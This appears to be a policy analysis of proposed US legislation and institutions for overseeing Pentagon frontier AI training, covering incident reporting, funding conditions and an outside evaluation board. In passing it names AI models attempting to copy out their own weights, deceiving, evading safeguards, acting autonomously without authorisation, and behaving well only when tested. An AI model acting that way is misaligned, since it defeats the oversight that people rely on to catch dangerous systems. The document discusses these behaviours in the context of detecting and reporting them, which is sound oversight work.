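S. 4656 is stricter about autonomous weapons. It would ban the Pentagon from developing or fielding most of them, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base against missiles. To field any other, the Pentagon would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. A committee could hold the resolution for only 20 days, and the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours. Requiring similar approval for large training runs would give Congress real power to stop one, but the bill does not do so.

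In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers such votes to waivers that need only a presidential finding and a report. The arms control scholar Michael Klare defends the exceptions in two of the bills as strict, but concedes that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

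### What contractors would have to report

S. 4656 would also make suppliers of frontier models report incidents to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, and seven days to report newly found deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have a week to notify the armed services committees. NSPM-11 has no such requirement.

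One clause may cover more than its drafters intended. The committees must also receive notice within seven days of "the discovery of a covered incident by the Department", and the definition of an incident is not limited to purchased models. Read literally, the clause would require the Pentagon to tell Congress if a model from its own laboratory tried to escape. Government lawyers would probably resist that reading, because the section's heading mentions only contractors. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to the bill.

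The defence secretary would decide which models count as "frontier", and could leave out an inconvenient one. The aviation exemption has the same weakness, because the Pentagon judges which of its own flights are sensitive.

The October bill has the same two deadlines but applies to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access a model's weights and whether the model has evaded safeguards, and certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate. Banks is mainly worried about spies, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* notes his concern about Chinese nationals working in American laboratories.

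Both bills rely on reports, which help most while somebody can still act on them. A stronger duty would apply before hand-over, because under NSPM-11 the company cannot switch the model off later. The company would give the Pentagon its full test results, a list of what it trained the model to refuse and any signs of deception, and the Pentagon could not accept the weights until its own testers had reviewed them.

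Duties placed on contractors would cover the way the Pentagon gets its models now. They might also cover a company that runs a government-owned laboratory, since S. 4656 includes contracts for training and development. They would not cover a laboratory staffed by civil servants.

### The defence act for fiscal 2027

Most of these ideas have a realistic chance only as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*) were still comparing it with a Senate committee's draft.

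A week later, Allison McManus argued in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that the act should include robust guardrails to ensure that the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations while "developing" military capabilities that use AI. Most of the rules Congress was considering apply at a later stage, to weapons and targeting.

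Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the two chambers' versions. The Senate committee's section 1647 would sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two tiers of risk, require more human judgement in the higher tier, and require reviews during design and before fielding. It would ban the use of AI for launching nuclear weapons, for certain domestic surveillance, and for lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office lists the same bans, but Slotkin's bill lets the defence secretary waive the ban on lethal force in some circumstances, while the committee's text does not.

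The House version would extend the Pentagon's weapons directive to software that recommends or influences decisions to use force. It would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could make protected disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. In a secret laboratory, an employee may be the only person who both notices a problem and wants to report it. The protection is weak for contractors, who could not lose work "on the basis of that report alone" but might if an official found a second reason.

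On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text. Neither chamber had passed it, and they disagreed about which other bills to attach, according to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The compromise may have kept, weakened or dropped any of the rules above. The research title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the leadership of the independent test office, outside scientific advice and a trial of automated tools for securing AI systems' data. Judging by its headings, that title gives no outsider authority over a training run.

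An office given new duties also needs the staff to carry them out. The Senate committee wanted the test office to confirm that autonomous weapons and targeting AI work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

### Using the money

The authorisation act sets policy, but the money comes from a separate appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November. A condition in the appropriations act could be very strong, because officials who spend money against a clear prohibition break the law. Congress could, for example, forbid spending on any training run above 10^26 operations until its committees had received an independent evaluation.

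In 2003 Congress stopped Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records, by cutting off its money. But a classified annex let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later traced parts of it to the NSA under other names. A funding condition on AI training would have to cover the secret budget too, and the intelligence committees would have to help enforce it.

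A president can also get around Congress's control of spending by declaring a national emergency. In 2019, after Congress had refused to pay for most of a border wall, President Trump declared one and redirected $3.6 billion from military construction to the wall. A president might try to use the same law to fund a data centre for a secret AI project.

### Designing a board for military AI

The Pentagon's own top leaders make up its steering committee on advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and that its busy members may leave the work to subordinates with less authority.

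A useful outside board would need a small permanent staff who could test models themselves. To catch a model that behaves well only when tested, they would need to run tests the laboratory had not seen, examine the training data and look for signs of deception inside the model. They could do this at the laboratory, without taking the weights away. The board would review each training run above a set size, and any model that showed an ability on an agreed list of dangerous abilities.

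The nuclear safety board lost its quorum because the White House left seats empty. Congress could reduce that risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive. Dismissals are harder to prevent. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a security-cleared body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, and left it without a quorum.

Congress could instead place the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss. The board could then inspect and report but not give orders, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A board with the power to stop a training run would have to sit in the executive branch, where the president may be able to dismantle it.

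A funding condition could solve part of this problem. The money for a run would become available 30 days after the board's report reached Congress, whatever the report concluded. Congress could use that time to hold a hearing or pass a law. The condition could not let a committee block the money, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a law. A bill from Senators Coons and Reed may conflict with that ruling. According to Just Security, some weapons could skip reviews under the bill if Congress has notice and "does not object".

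Outside evaluators could start sooner than a board. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the government on secret work since 1960. In a 2017 study for the Pentagon, it doubted that engineers could verify deep learning systems by their usual methods. But evaluators who depend on the Pentagon for work have to worry about giving it bad news. Two years after the study, the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract, and the group survived because the nuclear weapons agency took over as its sponsor.

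### Exempting missions but covering training

The exemptions in civilian law could be much narrower without exposing military operations. The FRONTIER Act, for example, could treat a federal agency as a developer once it trains a large enough model, while still exempting the armed forces' lawful use of it. In Europe, member states would have to make this change in their own laws.

A civilian regulator in the Commerce Department would struggle to stop a Pentagon laboratory, since the commerce and defence secretaries both answer to the president. An AI safety law would probably also include a waiver. American hazardous waste law lets the president exempt a federal site for a year at a time when the country's "paramount interest" requires it. In the 1990s, workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. The Environmental Protection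 Agency inspected the base, but in 1995 President Clinton exempted it from disclosing classified information under the law, and later presidents kept renewing the exemption. An AI law with a similar waiver might still let inspectors into a laboratory, but the public would not learn what they found.

### Would the companies' proposals bind a government?

In November 2026 the heads of two AI companies proposed much stronger limits on frontier development. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for frontier laboratories, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. The law would let the government block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

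Such a law would cover a Pentagon laboratory only if Congress's definition of a developer included one. Even then, the power to block training would be a weak protection, because the government would be deciding whether to block itself. The evaluators and the waiting period, however, could apply to a government laboratory without much change.

The plan from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would bind a government only if the government joined. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes an agreement among laboratories on limits that would rise over time, with each company showing adequate safeguards before it passed one. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is easy to game. Gaming would be harder to catch in a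 secret laboratory that measured its own models.

Competing companies that agree to hold back also risk breaking antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to deal with this in September. The Congressional Record contains an amendment from Senators Schiff and Banks on collaboration over AI security risks, which seems to be the same effort. An exemption would make it safer for companies to cooperate but would not bring in the Pentagon.

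If companies accepted limits and the government did not, a state project would become more attractive, because it would be the only legal way to build a model that exceeded those limits.

### Objections from the military side

Each additional person with access could leak secrets, but a few dozen evaluators would hardly add to the around four million Americans eligible for security clearances. The evaluators would still be unusually valuable targets, because they would know the weaknesses of several models. Keeping the tests on site and limiting each evaluator to one programme would reduce the risk.

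Delay is a serious problem in war, so S. 4656 allows notice after the fact. Training leaves more time for review because a frontier run usually takes months. A board could review the plans while engineers prepared the data, then check the model at set points during the run. An emergency may justify deploying a finished model immediately, but it seldom requires skipping a two-week review of a training run that is still months from finishing.

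Officers also worry about divided command, and they are right that no outside board should approve air strikes. A board that reviewed only a model's training and major changes to it would stay out of operations. The Navy's reactor programme has worked under two departments for decades.

The hardest objection to answer is that China would not accept such checks. Some are worth having anyway, because a stolen or uncontrolled model would hurt the country that built it regardless of what its rivals did. But a three-month review could erase a narrow US lead, however strong the safety case for it. An agreement with inspections could reduce that risk, but none exists for AI. Until one does, short reviews with fixed deadlines are easier to defend than an open-ended power to delay.

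### A first step

Incident reporting is the easiest place to start, because two senators from different parties already support it for contractors and the House version has its own programme. Congress could extend the duty to models that the government trains itself, and require that reports go to the intelligence committees as well as the armed services committees. It could then fund a small team of evaluators in the legislative branch, where GAO sits, and delay funding for very large training runs by 30 days to give the team time to report. These steps would let Congress learn about a dangerous run while it could still act, though they would not give any outsider a veto.

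The armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress would have to agree, as would the intelligence committees if the rules covered intelligence agencies. The president would then have to sign the law, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto, as they did when Trump vetoed the defence act for fiscal 2021. The sponsors of S. 4656 and the October bill will have to start again in 2027 unless the compromise act includes the reporting duties in those bills.

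Even after the law passed, the Pentagon would also have to agree. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court treated security clearances as a matter for the executive branch, so officials who disliked the evaluators could delay clearing them. Congress could avoid some of these delays by recruiting people who already have clearances, such as GAO's own auditors and scientists from the national laboratories.
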